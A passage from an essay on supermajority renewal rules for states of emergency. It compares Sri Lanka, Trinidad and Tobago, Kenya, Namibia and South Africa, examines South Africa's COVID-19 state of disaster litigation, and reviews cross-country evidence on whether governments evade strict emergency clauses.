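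It could do so because Jayewardene's United National Party held 140 of the 168 seats, well above the 112 needed for two-thirds. The party had won them in 1977 with just over half of the national vote, under a first-past-the-post system. South Africa, by contrast, elects its Assembly by proportional representation, so a party there needs close to 60 per cent of the vote to hold 60 per cent of the seats. In 1982 the United National Party extended the life of the Parliament elected in 1977 by six years through a referendum, which Udagama calls one of Sri Lanka's most violent electoral events.

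### Why did Sri Lanka repeal it?

The *Tenth Amendment to the Constitution* (1986) deleted paragraphs 8 and 9. An annotated text of the *Constitution of the Democratic Socialist Republic of Sri Lanka* gives the certification date as 6 August 1986, but an official copy of the amendment is dated 6 September. The amendment did not expressly repeal the matching rule in the *Public Security Ordinance*. The rule still appears in the published text, with an editor's note that it seems to have lapsed by implication.

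The amendment is a few lines long and gives no reason for the change. The motive isn't obvious, since the government was winning the two-thirds votes comfortably. It may have wanted to avoid needing at least 112 members to turn up and vote in favour every month. Or it may have been looking ahead to the next general election, which would use proportional representation and so make a two-thirds majority much less likely. When Sri Lanka held that election in 1989, the United National Party won 125 of 225 seats, 25 short of two-thirds. I have seen no direct evidence for either motive, but the second would explain why a party with five-sixths of the seats made the change.

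The repeal also showed that the rule was poorly protected. Amending the Sri Lankan constitution required two-thirds of all members, the same majority needed to renew a long emergency, so any government that could satisfy the rule could also abolish it. Later governments without that majority would then be free of the requirement. South Africa's rule is better protected against repeal, because amending section 37 takes more votes than renewing an emergency.

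Parliament soon weakened another check. The Centre for Policy Alternatives' *A State of Permanent Crisis* records that the Thirteenth Amendment of November 1987 sought to stop courts from reviewing the proclamation of an emergency. This was meant to leave Parliament, voting by simple majority, as the only body that could refuse one.

According to Udagama, Sri Lanka's Parliament renewed the state of emergency every 30 days as a ritual, without seriously examining whether it was necessary. A 1993 study she helped to lead found emergency regulations on edible salt, driving licences and the adoption of children. Apart from a short break in January 1989, the emergency continued until July 2001. It ended because the government, which needed only a simple majority to renew it, had lost its majority and did not ask Parliament for another extension.

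The old rule would have given the opposition a say much sooner. No party or alliance won 150 of the 225 seats at any general election from 1989 to 2020. The Sri Lanka Podujana Peramuna came closest, holding 145 during the political crisis of July 2022, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Sri Lanka*. Every government in that period would have needed votes from outside its own ranks to keep an emergency going for long. Some would probably have found them, especially at the height of the war, but they would have had to negotiate.

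A recent vote shows how much it matters whether a threshold is measured against votes cast or all members. The Morning (2026) reported that Sri Lanka's Parliament extended a state of emergency on 9 June 2026 by 135 votes to 7. That is 95 per cent of the votes cast, which would satisfy even Ackerman's highest step if his percentages applied to votes cast. But it is exactly 60 per cent of all 225 members, which would just have met South Africa's threshold for a later extension and fallen 15 votes short of Sri Lanka's old one.

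The old threshold would have applied only if the emergency had already reached 90 days. Even then, the government could probably have met it. The governing alliance, National People's Power, won 159 seats in 2024, so at least 24 of its members must have been absent or abstained. Under the old rule, the government would have had a strong reason to make them attend.

There has been at least one attempt to bring back a two-thirds vote. A ministerial committee suggested that Parliament approve any declaration of emergency by two-thirds. This would have been stricter than the 1978 rule, because the higher majority would have applied from the first vote. Samarasinghe (2017), in *Sri Lankan president insists on retaining emergency powers*, reported that President Maithripala Sirisena had ordered officials to remove the proposal from a national human rights plan. The report appeared on the World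 Socialist Web Site, which was very hostile to the government.

### Trinidad and Tobago's Senate and Kenya's three-quarters

Section 10 of Trinidad and Tobago's 1976 constitution required a rising majority before South Africa or Sri Lanka did. The president's proclamation lasts 15 days. The House of Representatives can then extend it by a simple majority, for up to three months at a time and six months in total. Any further extension, again of up to three months, needs the votes of three-fifths of all the members of both houses.

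The second step therefore raises the threshold and brings in another chamber, the Senate. The prime minister chooses 16 of its 31 appointed members, the leader of the opposition 6 and the president 9. Three-fifths of the Senate is 19 votes, so a government whose own senators all vote yes still needs three more, however many seats it won at the election. Even a landslide could not give it the position that the United National Party had in Sri Lanka.

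The drawback is that unelected senators may decide whether the emergency continues. Their independence also depends on the president's, and the members of both houses elect the president. A party that dominates Parliament for long enough could choose a friendly president, who could then choose friendly senators. But this would take longer than winning one election and be more visible.

Kenya's rule is the strictest of the four. Article 58 of its 2010 constitution closely resembles section 37 in its list of grounds and its requirement of a public debate, but sets shorter periods and higher thresholds. A declaration lasts up to 14 days, and each extension up to two months. The first extension needs two-thirds of all members of the National Assembly, and later ones need three-quarters. In a 400-seat chamber, those thresholds would be 267 and 300 votes, so 134 members could block the first extension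 and 101 could block a later one.

Kenya's high threshold for the first extension gives up some of the benefits that Ackerman expected from an easy first approval, since the government may need the votes of doubtful legislators from the start. It makes more sense where people distrust the initial declaration as well as the renewals, but it carries a greater risk that a justified emergency will end after two weeks.

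### Flat supermajorities and graded emergencies

Some constitutions require the same supermajority for every renewal. Article 26 of Namibia's 1990 constitution requires two-thirds of all members of the National Assembly to approve an emergency, within 7 days if the Assembly is sitting or has been summoned and within 30 if not. The same majority can extend it for up to six months at a time. South Africa's interim constitution had a similar rule, with shorter extensions.

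The next table shows how many votes each rule would require in a 400-seat chamber with every member present and voting.

| Rule | Time before any vote | First vote | Later votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trinidad and Tobago, 1976 | 15 days | 201 | 240 after six months of extensions, in both houses |
| Sri Lanka, 1978 to 1986 | 14 days | 201 | 267 after 90 days |
| Namibia, 1990 | 7 or 30 days | 267 | 267 |
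| South Africa, 1993 | 21 days | 267 | 267 |
| South Africa, 1996 | 21 days | 201 | 240 |
| Kenya, 2010 | 14 days | 267 | 300 |
| Ackerman's proposal | 7 or 14 days | 201 | 240, 280, then 320 |

Namibia's rule is stricter than South Africa's current one at every vote, but for a long time it restrained the government no more than South Africa's did. SWAPO, which has governed since independence, won more than two-thirds of the seats at every election from 1994 to 2014 and fell just below that level in 2019. As in South Africa, other parties gained a say under the rule only when the dominant party declined.

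Spain grades emergencies by seriousness instead of duration. Welikala describes three levels. The government can declare a state of alarm alone and inform the legislature, but it needs prior approval for a state of emergency, and only the legislature can declare a state of siege. This is another way to require more agreement for greater powers, but it doesn't specifically address an emergency that stays at one level for years. Welikala also cites a warning from the legal scholars Oren Gross and Fionnuala Ní Aoláin that mild categories may get people used to living under an emergency, making it easier to move to a more severe one.

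India adopted a flat supermajority in 1978, the same year as Sri Lanka's rule and soon after Indira Gandhi's emergency of 1975 to 1977. Each house must approve a national emergency by two-thirds of the members present and voting, who must also be a majority of all members. Both houses must vote again under the same rule every six months to renew it. Germany uses the same combination of majorities for a state of defence.

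India made it much easier to end an emergency than to continue one. A simple majority in the lower house can force the president to revoke the proclamation at any time. Trinidad and Tobago's House of Representatives has the same power. In both countries, a government that wins a supermajority and then loses its ordinary majority may lose its emergency powers before they are due to expire.

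## Why did South Africa not use its emergency clause during COVID-19?

South Africa spent about two years of the COVID-19 pandemic under a state of disaster, which a minister can declare and extend without a vote of the National Assembly. The president never declared a state of emergency, so the rising majorities in section 37 never applied. The main legal reason is that section 37 allows a state of emergency only when it is needed to restore "peace and order", and the first party to challenge the choice in court did not argue that the pandemic had created that need. Courts at every level upheld the disaster law, most recently the Constitutional Court of South Africa, by six to three, in *Democratic Alliance v Minister of Co-operative Governance and Traditional Affairs and Others* (2026). The government avoided all the votes that section 37 would have required, but nothing in these cases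 shows that it chose a state of disaster for that reason.

### Two years of monthly extensions

South Africa recorded its first case on 5 March 2020. Ten days later Nkosazana Dlamini Zuma, the minister for co-operative governance and traditional affairs, declared a national state of disaster. The government first closed schools and banned gatherings of more than 100 people. On 23 March President Cyril Ramaphosa announced a 21-day national lockdown, starting at midnight on 26 March. The government extended it to the end of April and then moved to a system of five alert levels. Level 4 applied in May and level 3 from the start of June.

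According to the High Court of South Africa's *Freedom Front Plus v President of the Republic of South Africa* (2020), the first lockdown confined everyone except key workers to their homes, apart from a few strictly controlled trips. It also closed all non-essential businesses, and soldiers helped the police enforce it. Level 4 brought a curfew from 8pm to 6am and allowed outdoor exercise only between 6am and 9am, within five kilometres of home.

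Some of the rules were very detailed. Ministers banned the sale of tobacco, restricted alcohol and public transport, and stopped shops from selling hot cooked food. The trade minister issued directions on which clothes, shoes and bedding people could buy. Officials moved thousands of residents out of crowded informal settlements. Anyone who broke the regulations could be fined, imprisoned for up to six months, or both.

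The declaration was due to lapse in mid-June 2020, but the minister kept extending it, by up to a month at a time. Ellis (2022) dates the end of the lockdown regime to April 2022, so there must have been about 22 extensions. The Assembly would have had to vote about eight times to keep a state of emergency in force for as long. The first vote would have been due by 5 April 2020 and required 201 members in favour. Each later vote would have required 240, ten more than the ANC had.

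### Section 27 of the Disaster Management Act

The Disaster Management Act of 2002 covers floods and droughts as well as epidemics. It defines a disaster as an event that causes or threatens death, disease, damage or serious disruption on a scale too large for the people affected to handle with their own resources. The head of the National Disaster Management Centre must first classify the disaster as national. The minister may then declare a national state of disaster under section 27 if existing law and contingency plans are inadequate, or if "other special circumstances", which the Act does not define, warrant it.

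The declaration lapses after three months. The minister can extend it one month at a time by publishing a notice in the official gazette, and the Act sets no limit on the number of extensions. The Assembly does not vote at any stage. The minister's only specific reporting duty to Parliament is to pass on an annual report about the Centre's activities.

During the disaster the minister can make regulations on many subjects, including evacuation, the movement of people and goods, and the sale of alcohol. The regulations can also cover "other steps that may be necessary" to contain the disaster. The minister must consult the responsible cabinet colleague and can use the powers only as far as necessary to protect the public or deal with the disaster's effects. In *Democratic Alliance v Minister of Co-operative Governance and Traditional Affairs* (2024), a majority of South Africa's Supreme Court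 of Appeal held that each extension must also be necessary, judged by objective facts rather than the minister's opinion.

The next table compares this regime with a state of emergency, which section 37 and the State of Emergency Act of 1997 govern together.

| | State of disaster | State of emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Who declares it | A minister | The president |
| Threshold | The people affected cannot cope alone, and existing law is inadequate or special circumstances apply | A threat to the life of the nation, and a need to restore peace and order |
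| First period | Three months | 21 days |
| Extensions | One month at a time, by the minister | Up to three months at a time, by Assembly vote (201 votes, then 240) |
| Limits on rights | Must be "reasonable and justifiable" | Can go further where the emergency strictly requires it, except for certain protected rights |
| Detention without trial | No | Yes, with safeguards |
| Assembly's power to cancel regulations | None in the Act | Yes, under the 1997 Act |
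| Courts | Ordinary judicial review | Express power to rule on the declaration, extensions and measures |

The Disaster Management Act stops applying to a disaster from the date the president declares a state of emergency to deal with it. No judge in these cases had to decide whether the disaster powers would revive if the Assembly later refused to extend the emergency. If they did, a government that lost a vote requiring 60 per cent support could bring back most of the same restrictions the next day.

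### Would a state of emergency have been lawful?

The Freedom Front Plus, a small opposition party, supported the declaration of 15 March 2020. According to the government, the party also backed the measures that followed, and its leader attended Ramaphosa's briefings. But the party had hoped the disaster would last no more than 21 days. It went to court in May, when Ramaphosa announced that many restrictions would continue. It argued that the Disaster Management Act was unconstitutional because the government was imposing restrictions as severe as those of an emergency without section 37's safeguards, and that the government should have declared a state of emergency instead.

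The High Court rejected both arguments on 6 July 2020. It rejected the first by distinguishing between limiting a right and derogating from it. Section 36 of the constitution allows the state to limit rights at any time if it can show that the limit is "reasonable and justifiable in an open and democratic society". A state of emergency lets the government derogate from rights, which means going beyond what section 36 allows. On the court's reading, the safeguards in section 37 exist to make up for this loss of protection, so a state of disaster does not need them because it leaves the ordinary protection in place.

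The court answered the second argument more bluntly. The judges wrote that declaring an emergency would have been "an obviously irrational and illegal act", because nobody had suggested to them that the pandemic threatened the life of the nation or that the government needed to restore peace.

The court was probably too confident about the threat to the life of the nation. Section 37 lists natural disaster among its grounds, and Ramaphosa had warned of "a human catastrophe of enormous proportions". The Supreme Court of Appeal later called the pandemic the biggest threat to the country since the Spanish influenza a century earlier. But section 37 also requires that the declaration be "necessary to restore peace and order", which is much harder to satisfy when people are ill rather than rioting. A court could perhaps read "order" to include working hospitals and open schools, but that would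 stretch the text to give the government more power, which South African judges have good historical reasons to avoid. A cautious government lawyer could therefore have recommended the disaster route without counting votes in the Assembly.

### What the Democratic Alliance asked for

The Democratic Alliance (DA), then the official opposition, began its own case on 18 May 2020. It accepted that ministers must be able to act quickly in a disaster and did not ask for Parliament to approve regulations in advance. It wanted the minister to present every declaration, extension and regulation to the Assembly, which could then cancel any of them by resolution. Cancellation would not undo anything officials had already done. The DA took this model from the State of Emergency Act.

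The DA's proposal was much weaker than section 37. An emergency ends unless enough members vote to extend it, but under the DA's wording a disaster would have continued unless a majority voted to end it. The ANC's 230 members could have defeated every such motion. A complete victory in court would therefore have let the opposition of 2020 put the restrictions to a public vote, but not end them alone.

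The High Court ruled against the DA in March 2021, by two to one. The majority followed the Freedom Front Plus ruling on the comparison with emergencies. It added that Parliament has to delegate because it cannot predict what form a disaster will take, makes laws slowly and may not be sitting when one strikes. The dissenting judge, Matojane, thought the delegation too open-ended and objected that ministers make rules with less transparency, debate and public participation than Parliament does.

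The majority's point about speed is strong for the first few weeks, but it does little to explain why the minister should still be extending the state of disaster alone a year later. By then, Parliament had adopted rules for virtual sittings, and its committees had been questioning ministers since April 2020.

The Supreme Court of Appeal upheld the law in April 2024, four to one. The majority listed ten constraints on the minister, including the Centre's prior classification, the duty to consult colleagues, and the short duration of each extension. It also held that Parliament could already supervise the minister. Committees could summon ministers and demand documents, members could put questions, and the Assembly could remove the whole cabinet by a vote of no confidence. In the majority's view, the DA had produced no evidence that these powers had failed.

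Makgoka, the dissenting judge, wrote the most sustained comparison of the two regimes. He concluded that the minister could impose every restriction in a disaster that the president could impose in an emergency, except detention without trial. He pointed to the curfew, the closed businesses, and the people whom the security forces had arrested or killed during enforcement. The United Nations had named South Africa among 15 countries with troubling allegations of police abuse during lockdowns.

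Makgoka was also unimpressed by the committee hearings because the Disaster Management Act did not require them. In his view they had happened "out of the goodwill of Parliament", and a more compliant Parliament might do nothing in the next disaster. He thought that Parliament should normally approve both the declaration and any extension, or ratify the declaration as soon as possible if there was no time for prior approval. His proposal was closer to section 37 than the DA's wording was, though he did not propose anything above a simple majority.

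### The Constitutional Court divides six to three

The Constitutional Court dismissed the DA's final appeal on 27 February 2026. Justice Theron, writing for the majority, relied like the earlier courts on the difference between limitation and derogation. In a disaster, the state must justify every limit on a right under section 36, but in an emergency, a measure that fails that test can still survive if the emergency strictly requires it. Theron accepted that lockdown rules could look like emergency rules. But she said this resemblance alone did not require section 37's safeguards, because many ordinary statutes, such as those on environmental management and animal diseases, also let ministers make regulations that limit rights.

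Theron then used section 37 to argue against the DA. Even in a state of emergency, the constitution gives the Assembly a vote only on extending the declaration. The power to cancel individual emergency regulations comes from the 1997 Act, which the constitution did not require Parliament to pass. The DA was therefore asking for more control over disaster regulations than the constitution requires over emergency regulations.

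This is a good answer about regulations. The DA's wording also covered extensions, and the answer does not work for those because section 37 requires a vote on them, by a rising majority. On extensions, the majority has to rely on its first argument, that the votes exist because a state of emergency permits derogation from rights, which a state of disaster does not.

The remaining arguments concerned the roles of Parliament and the courts. The constitution obliges the Assembly to oversee the executive but lets it choose how. Another clause says that legislation "may" require Parliament to approve regulations, which Theron read as leaving the matter to Parliament. A parliamentary veto over regulations also goes beyond oversight, because it gives Parliament control of an executive function. If judges required a veto here, they would cast doubt on every statute that gives ministers broad powers,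 and Theron found no clear test in the minority judgment for which statutes needed one.

Parliament could always amend the Disaster Management Act, and Theron objected to a court order giving the DA what it had failed to win through legislation. During the pandemic, however, no amendment could pass against the ANC's 230 votes. Since the 2024 election, the other parties have together held 241 seats, so they could now amend the Act without the ANC if they all agreed.

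Justice Tshiqi, writing for the minority, objected that the minister had the final say over laws this broad, though she did not accept that the state of disaster amounted to a state of emergency under another name. The minister could restrict movement nationwide, create crimes and authorise other people to issue directions. Parliament would normally make such rules itself. In her view, the need for speed justified letting a minister make them temporarily, but only if Parliament could overrule them.

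On this view, the committee hearings were irrelevant. Parliament had listed more than a dozen ministers and public bodies that briefed its committees in the first months of the pandemic. Tshiqi did not dispute this, but asked what would have happened if a committee, or the whole of Parliament, had disagreed with the minister. The law did not cover that situation. Tshiqi also thought Parliament could not override the minister on its own initiative, because doing so without a clause in the Act to authorise it would itself breach the separation of powers.

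Tshiqi would have given Parliament 24 months to fix the law. In the meantime, the Assembly could have cancelled disaster regulations by resolution, under wording close to the DA's. Such a power need not slow the first response. In Australia, Zambia and Kenya, ministers' regulations take effect first, and parliament then has a few weeks to annul them. In 1999, a report that the Assembly commissioned from the law professor Hugh Corder recommended a similar power for South Africa, but Parliament never adopted it as a general rule. Theron thought such examples showed only that a legislature may choose to have a veto.

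Of the 17 judges who heard the DA's case at its three levels, five would have struck section 27 down.

### How much did the courts restrain the government?

The majority's position depends heavily on judicial review, because courts must enforce section 36 if it stays in force during a disaster. Theron was satisfied that they had done so, but Tshiqi thought they were too slow. The DA's own case took more than five years, and many regulations expired before any court ruled on them. Theron replied that delay affects all constitutional litigation, and that courts can hear urgent cases and grant temporary relief.

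Theron cited four COVID-19 cases as evidence that review worked, but their results are mixed. In *Duwayne Esau and Others v Minister of Co-Operative Governance and Traditional Affairs* (2021), the Supreme Court of Appeal upheld the level 4 regulations with two exceptions. It found no rational basis for the limits on exercise or the ban on hot food, and remarked that distinguishing between a hot piece of chicken and a cold one was arbitrary. Level 4 had ended eight months earlier. The same court ruled against the tobacco ban in 2022. In *De Beer*, another of the four cases, it reversed a High Court judgment that had struck down lockdown regulations, partly because the challengers had never properly specified their case.

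The fourth case was the High Court of South Africa's *Helen Suzman Foundation v Speaker of the National Assembly* (2020). The foundation wanted Parliament to pass a dedicated COVID-19 law, after which the minister's disaster powers would end. It did not claim that the limits on rights were unconstitutional. The minister kept the disaster powers until 2022.

The courts removed some badly reasoned rules, but usually after the rules had stopped mattering. None of the four cases decided whether the state of disaster itself should continue, which a renewal vote would have settled. The courts could have reviewed an extension, but Tshiqi identified a limit that faster hearings would not remove. Judges can strike down a decision because it is unlawful, but not because most of the people's representatives, or 40 per cent of them, think the state of disaster should end.

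### The bill that would have added the votes

Parliament could have closed the gap by passing the Disaster Management Amendment Bill of 2021, a private member's bill that would have added section 37's rising majorities to the rules on extending a state of disaster. The *Disaster Management Amendment Bill [B2-2021] Submission*, a comment on the bill to the responsible parliamentary committee, said that Parliament had no role in declaring, extending or ending a state of disaster.

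The bill did not become law. It could not pass in 2021 without ANC support, and the ANC had little reason to support a change that would have made the party depend on opposition votes during a pandemic. The Act, as the Constitutional Court quoted it in February 2026, still let the minister extend a state of disaster alone, one month at a time.

There was also a reasonable objection to requiring 60 per cent of the Assembly to extend every long disaster: 161 members could block an extension meant to keep flood relief going, even if nobody's freedom of movement was at stake. Most of South Africa's national disasters have been environmental, such as floods and severe weather. Theron counted only two others, the pandemic and a brief disaster over electricity shortages in 2023. Tshiqi observed that the regulations for the electricity disaster did not affect rights such as movement and housing.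 A rising majority would therefore have been easier to justify for the COVID-19 restrictions than for disasters in general.

### Evasion, or the milder regime?

There is very little evidence about motive. The DA accepted that the minister had probably acted in good faith. Tshiqi cited the chief executive of the South African Human Rights Commission, who compared the lockdown to a state of emergency and attributed the reluctance to declare one to the country's memory of apartheid. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from an outside observer. Ellis reported that a court had given Dlamini Zuma until 9 December 2022 to release the records behind the regulations, including the reasons for extending the disaster. Those records would be the best place to look for evidence that the voting rule influenced the decision.

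The supermajority requirement does not seem to have mattered much in March 2020, since the ANC had enough seats to win the first vote on its own. By July it would have needed ten more votes, exactly the number of seats held by the Freedom Front Plus, which had supported the declaration. But by the end of May both that party and the DA were challenging the disaster law in court, so the extra votes would have been harder to find. The requirement therefore gave the government a stronger reason to stay with the disaster regime than to choose it initially.

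Evasion can also mean achieving the ends of emergency rule by a legal route that the renewal rule does not cover, whatever the government intended. The lockdown comes close to this. Whether the curfew was a limitation or a derogation of rights made little difference to someone confined at home. The distinction was supposed to matter in court, but most of the level 4 restrictions survived even the stricter test applied there. This supports Makgoka's view that section 27 gives a minister nearly everything a pandemic might require.

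However, a state of emergency would have given the government the power to derogate from rights and to detain people without trial, as the apartheid government had done. Few critics of the lockdown would have wanted that in exchange for votes in the Assembly. Makgoka's approach and the 2021 bill both avoided this trade-off by adding a vote to the milder regime.

Every court that has ruled so far has found the government's choice in March 2020 lawful, and it was probably the better of the two options. The later extensions are harder to defend because by 2021 the government could no longer claim it had no time to consult the Assembly, yet the minister was still renewing restrictions on the whole population by notice in the gazette.

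## Do strict renewal rules push governments towards other powers?

A strict renewal rule restrains only governments that use the emergency clause. Critics of such rules therefore expect a government that can no longer easily win the renewal vote to switch to another route if one offers similar powers without a vote. South Africa's state of disaster fits this pattern, whatever the government's motive.

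A government is more tempted to switch to other powers when it lacks more votes and would lose less power by switching. Under Ackerman's thresholds, the coalition with 230 of 400 seats has no reason to switch until the 60 per cent step, when it needs ten opposition members who will want something in return. It will probably switch to a disaster statute if one offers nearly the same powers, but will probably negotiate if it badly wants a curfew and the statute does not allow one.

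A flat two-thirds rule would tempt governments to use other powers from the first day of an emergency. A rising majority delays that temptation, so governments that evade the rule would probably start under the emergency clause and switch to other powers at about the time the threshold rises.

The ten opposition members can demand milder measures only because the coalition needs their votes. A coalition that could use a disaster statute instead can refuse those demands. Even if it never uses the statute, the minority loses much of the bargaining power that Ackerman wanted to give it.

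Governments do not switch to other powers when those powers are too weak. The Solomon Islands declared a constitutional emergency before it had recorded any COVID-19 cases, because no other law gave it enough authority to close its borders (Houlihan and Underwood, 2021, *Emergency Law Responses and the COVID-19 Pandemic*).

### Other statutes and decree powers

The simplest way to evade strict renewal rules is to use an existing statute or decree power. Some observers think Poland's government relied on ordinary laws in 2020 to avoid the parliamentary review that a constitutional emergency would have allowed. But the government may have cared more about holding the presidential election due that May, because Poland's constitution forbids elections during an emergency and for 90 days afterwards.

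Argentina's president, Alberto Fernández, issued about 50 emergency decrees during the pandemic and never declared a state of emergency. India's government imposed a strict national lockdown by executive order, without involving parliament. *This time is different* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2021) suggests that both governments avoided declaring a formal emergency because earlier abuses had made emergencies unpopular.

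India is weak evidence for the critics' view that strict renewal rules push governments towards other powers. Its constitution requires a two-thirds vote to approve and renew a national emergency, but since 1978 it has allowed one only for war, external aggression or armed rebellion, so a pandemic would not have qualified even if the government had enough votes.

Angola's switch to other powers came closer to the expected timing. The president declared an emergency in March 2020, extended it three times through May, and then replaced it with a "state of calamity", which carried different powers. Houlihan and Underwood link such changes to the course of the pandemic and report no sign that the extensions had become harder to get.

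### Making the measures permanent

A legislature can usually pass an ordinary law by simple majority, so an escalating rule can make a permanent measure easier to adopt than a temporary one. At Ackerman's 70 per cent step, a government in the 400-seat chamber needs 280 votes to keep a curfew for two more months, but could put the same curfew into a statute with no end date with 201. The main obstacle is that an ordinary law cannot derogate from constitutional rights, so courts could strike down the harshest measures. This protection works only if the courts are independent and willing to act.

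According to Scheppele's *States of Emergency as a Script for Undermining Constitutional Government* (2023), Colombia's parliament permanently adopted in 1962 all the temporary emergency decrees issued between 1949 and 1958. Emergency laws can also survive unused. Greece wrote some for its emergency of 1946 to 1950, and its rulers used them again in 1967, although the laws conflicted with the constitution adopted in the meantime.

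France ended its two-year emergency in November 2017, just after passing a law that kept weaker versions of several emergency powers. Officials could still restrict a suspect's movements and close places of worship, but they now needed a judge's approval to search homes. Parliament made these powers permanent in 2021. Renewing the emergency had required only an ordinary majority, so a supermajority rule cannot explain the change. Governments evidently find permanent powers attractive even when renewals are easy, though a harder renewal vote would make them more attractive.

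A government with enough seats can also repeal the renewal rule, as Sri Lanka's did in 1986.

### A new declaration or a new name

Egypt has the clearest record of fresh declarations. Under its 2014 constitution, a majority of all members of the House of Representatives must approve an emergency of up to three months, and two-thirds must approve an extension of up to three more. The constitution also allows only one extension. President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi declared an emergency in April 2017. Until October 2021, he declared a new one a few days after each permitted period ran out.

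Sisi's supporters dominated the House, so he could probably have won a two-thirds vote whenever he needed one. He was avoiding the limit of one extension, which supports Ackerman's objection to fixed limits. But each new declaration also lowered the required vote from two-thirds back to a bare majority. A government short of votes could declare a new emergency to avoid the two-thirds vote, unless the constitution carried the higher threshold over to the next declaration, as Ackerman's proposal does.

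Relabelling an emergency takes more legal work. Under the French law of 1955 that governed the emergency after the 2015 attacks, a declaration lapses after 12 days unless Parliament extends it. In March 2020 France created a separate "state of health emergency" with many similar features, which the government could maintain for a month before Parliament had to vote. Parliament passed this law, which gave later governments more time without a vote.

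The new name was also misleading in Bangladesh, where the government called its 2020 shutdown a "general holiday" and large numbers of people travelled across the country instead of staying home.

### Acting without legal authority

Some governments act without clear legal authority. *The Bound Executive* (Ginsburg and Versteeg, 2020) surveyed the legal basis of the pandemic response in just over a hundred countries. In at least ten, including China, Belarus, Cambodia and Tanzania, the response had no clear legal basis, according to a summary of the data in *Emergency Powers During the Pandemic* (Arnhart, 2020). All ten were authoritarian. Their rulers had little to fear from a parliamentary vote at any threshold, so these cases are weak evidence about renewal rules.

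Serbia's government banned gatherings of more than 100 people, declared an emergency four days later, and then argued that the ban prevented parliament from meeting. Parliament therefore did not confirm the emergency, although the constitution required it to. In Sri Lanka, observers suggest that the government imposed its lockdown without a constitutional emergency partly because declaring one would have meant recalling the parliament it had already dissolved. Both governments avoided any parliamentary vote, not a supermajority in particular, which suggests that even a modest requirement can prompt evasion.

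Courts can sometimes force a government back to the legislature. Kosovo's Constitutional Court ruled that the government could not restrict freedom of movement by decree, because the measure needed an act of parliament. The line between lawful and unlawful action is less clear in Denmark. *Covid-19 and Emergency laws in Denmark* describes an unwritten doctrine of "constitutional necessity" that permits exceptional measures without a declared emergency if the threat to the state is serious enough. A voting rule attached to declared emergencies would not apply to measures taken under this doctrine.

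### What the cross-country evidence measures

During the pandemic, governments could choose between declaring a constitutional emergency and using ordinary legislation. A slight majority of the 106 countries in Ginsburg and Versteeg's survey cited ordinary legislation as the basis for their powers, although most of them could have declared a constitutional emergency. According to Arnhart, only 43 per cent of countries with a constitutional emergency clause had declared an emergency. Houlihan and Underwood found no clear relationship between a country's level of democracy and its choice. They gave more weight to factors such as past abuse of states of emergency and whether existing laws were adequate.

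The most direct test of substitution is Bjørnskov and Voigt's 2021 study of the first wave of Covid-19, when 99 governments declared an emergency by 10 May 2020. The study tracked 158 countries day by day, dropping each one once it had declared an emergency. It scored how difficult each constitution made it to declare an emergency and how much extra power a declaration gave the executive. It also scored how far the executive could make law by decree in normal times.

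If governments use decrees instead of declaring emergencies, those with strong decree powers should declare fewer emergencies. The table divides countries at the median on each score and shows the share of governments in each group that declared one.

| | Weak decree powers | Strong decree powers |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies, emergency adds little power | 79% | 41% |
| Democracies, emergency adds much power | 79% | 60% |
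| Autocracies, emergency adds little power | 18% | 45% |
| Autocracies, emergency adds much power | 57% | 20% |

The democracies fit the prediction well. Those with strong decree powers declared emergencies less often in both rows, and the gap is twice as large (38 points against 19) where an emergency would have added little power. The results for autocracies are mixed. Where an emergency added little power, autocracies with strong decree powers declared emergencies more often, the opposite of what substitution predicts. Bjørnskov and Voigt conclude that decrees were a substitute in both kinds of regime, but they compare only countries that have weak decree powers and a strong emergency clause with countries that have strong decree powers and a weak clause, so two things change at once. The percentages also seem to be simple shares, so other differences between the countries could explain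 part of the pattern.

The evasion critique also depends on difficult procedures driving governments away from declaring emergencies, and the evidence for this is weaker. The extra power an emergency conferred and the number of infections both strongly predicted declarations, but the difficulty of declaring an emergency did not. There was some sign that difficulty mattered more in democracies than in autocracies, but the effect was not statistically significant among the 95 democracies alone.

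*Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2018) found that, before the pandemic, governments declared emergencies more often when the constitution made it easier. Governments facing a strict clause may have gone without emergency powers, as the drafters intended, or they may have found similar powers elsewhere. A count of declarations cannot distinguish between these explanations.

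### Do stricter clauses lead to lawbreaking?

Researchers have also studied when governments break their own emergency rules. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, examined 853 declarations and classed 115 of them, about 13 per cent, as unlawful. They counted an emergency as unlawful if the government broke the law in declaring or conducting it, or prolonged it past the constitutional limit. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies.

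One finding that supports the critics is that emergencies were more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber had to approve the declaration. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, for example, the president did not obtain both chambers' approval for a pandemic emergency, and the Constitutional Court was faulted for allowing this. But the pattern may arise partly because each added requirement is another rule a government can break, so a government that skips a second vote has not necessarily behaved worse than one whose constitution never required it.

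Other findings link looser emergency provisions to more unlawful behaviour. In the working-paper version, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2021) looked separately at 97 emergencies that followed domestic events and found that unlawful ones were more common where the constitution listed more grounds for declaring an emergency. In *Covid and the Constitution*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) found that more permissive emergency provisions also went with a higher risk of unlawful behaviour during the pandemic. These results suggest that strictness is not the main cause of lawbreaking.

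The 2026 paper also found that unlawful pandemic emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies, and that a stronger rule of law raised the risk. One possible explanation for this surprising result is that independent courts and a free press expose illegality that would go unnoticed elsewhere. Another is that autocrats already had the powers they wanted, so they had less need to break the rules.

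No cross-country study seems to have isolated the effect of supermajority renewal rules. Existing scores cover who declares an emergency, who must approve it and on what grounds. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* accepts that the size of the required majority should "ideally" count, but its index omits this, along with all emergency powers in ordinary statutes. The 2021 study stops in May 2020, before most governments would have faced a second or third renewal. A larger regression would probably not settle the question, because only a handful of constitutions have ever required a rising majority.

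Following the same government before and after a change in its renewal rule would be more informative. Some American states could be studied this way. All fifty governors used sweeping emergency measures during the pandemic, and many legislatures then cut back the governors' powers. *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers* (Schwab 2026) criticises these cuts as a shortsighted overcorrection. Kentucky, for example, now limits many of its governor's emergency orders to 30 days unless the legislature extends them. Researchers could check whether governors in these states turned to public health statutes or issued fewer orders. These states mostly require ordinary majorities, so the results would still be only indirect evidence about Ackerman's supermajority thresholds.

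### When diversion protects rights

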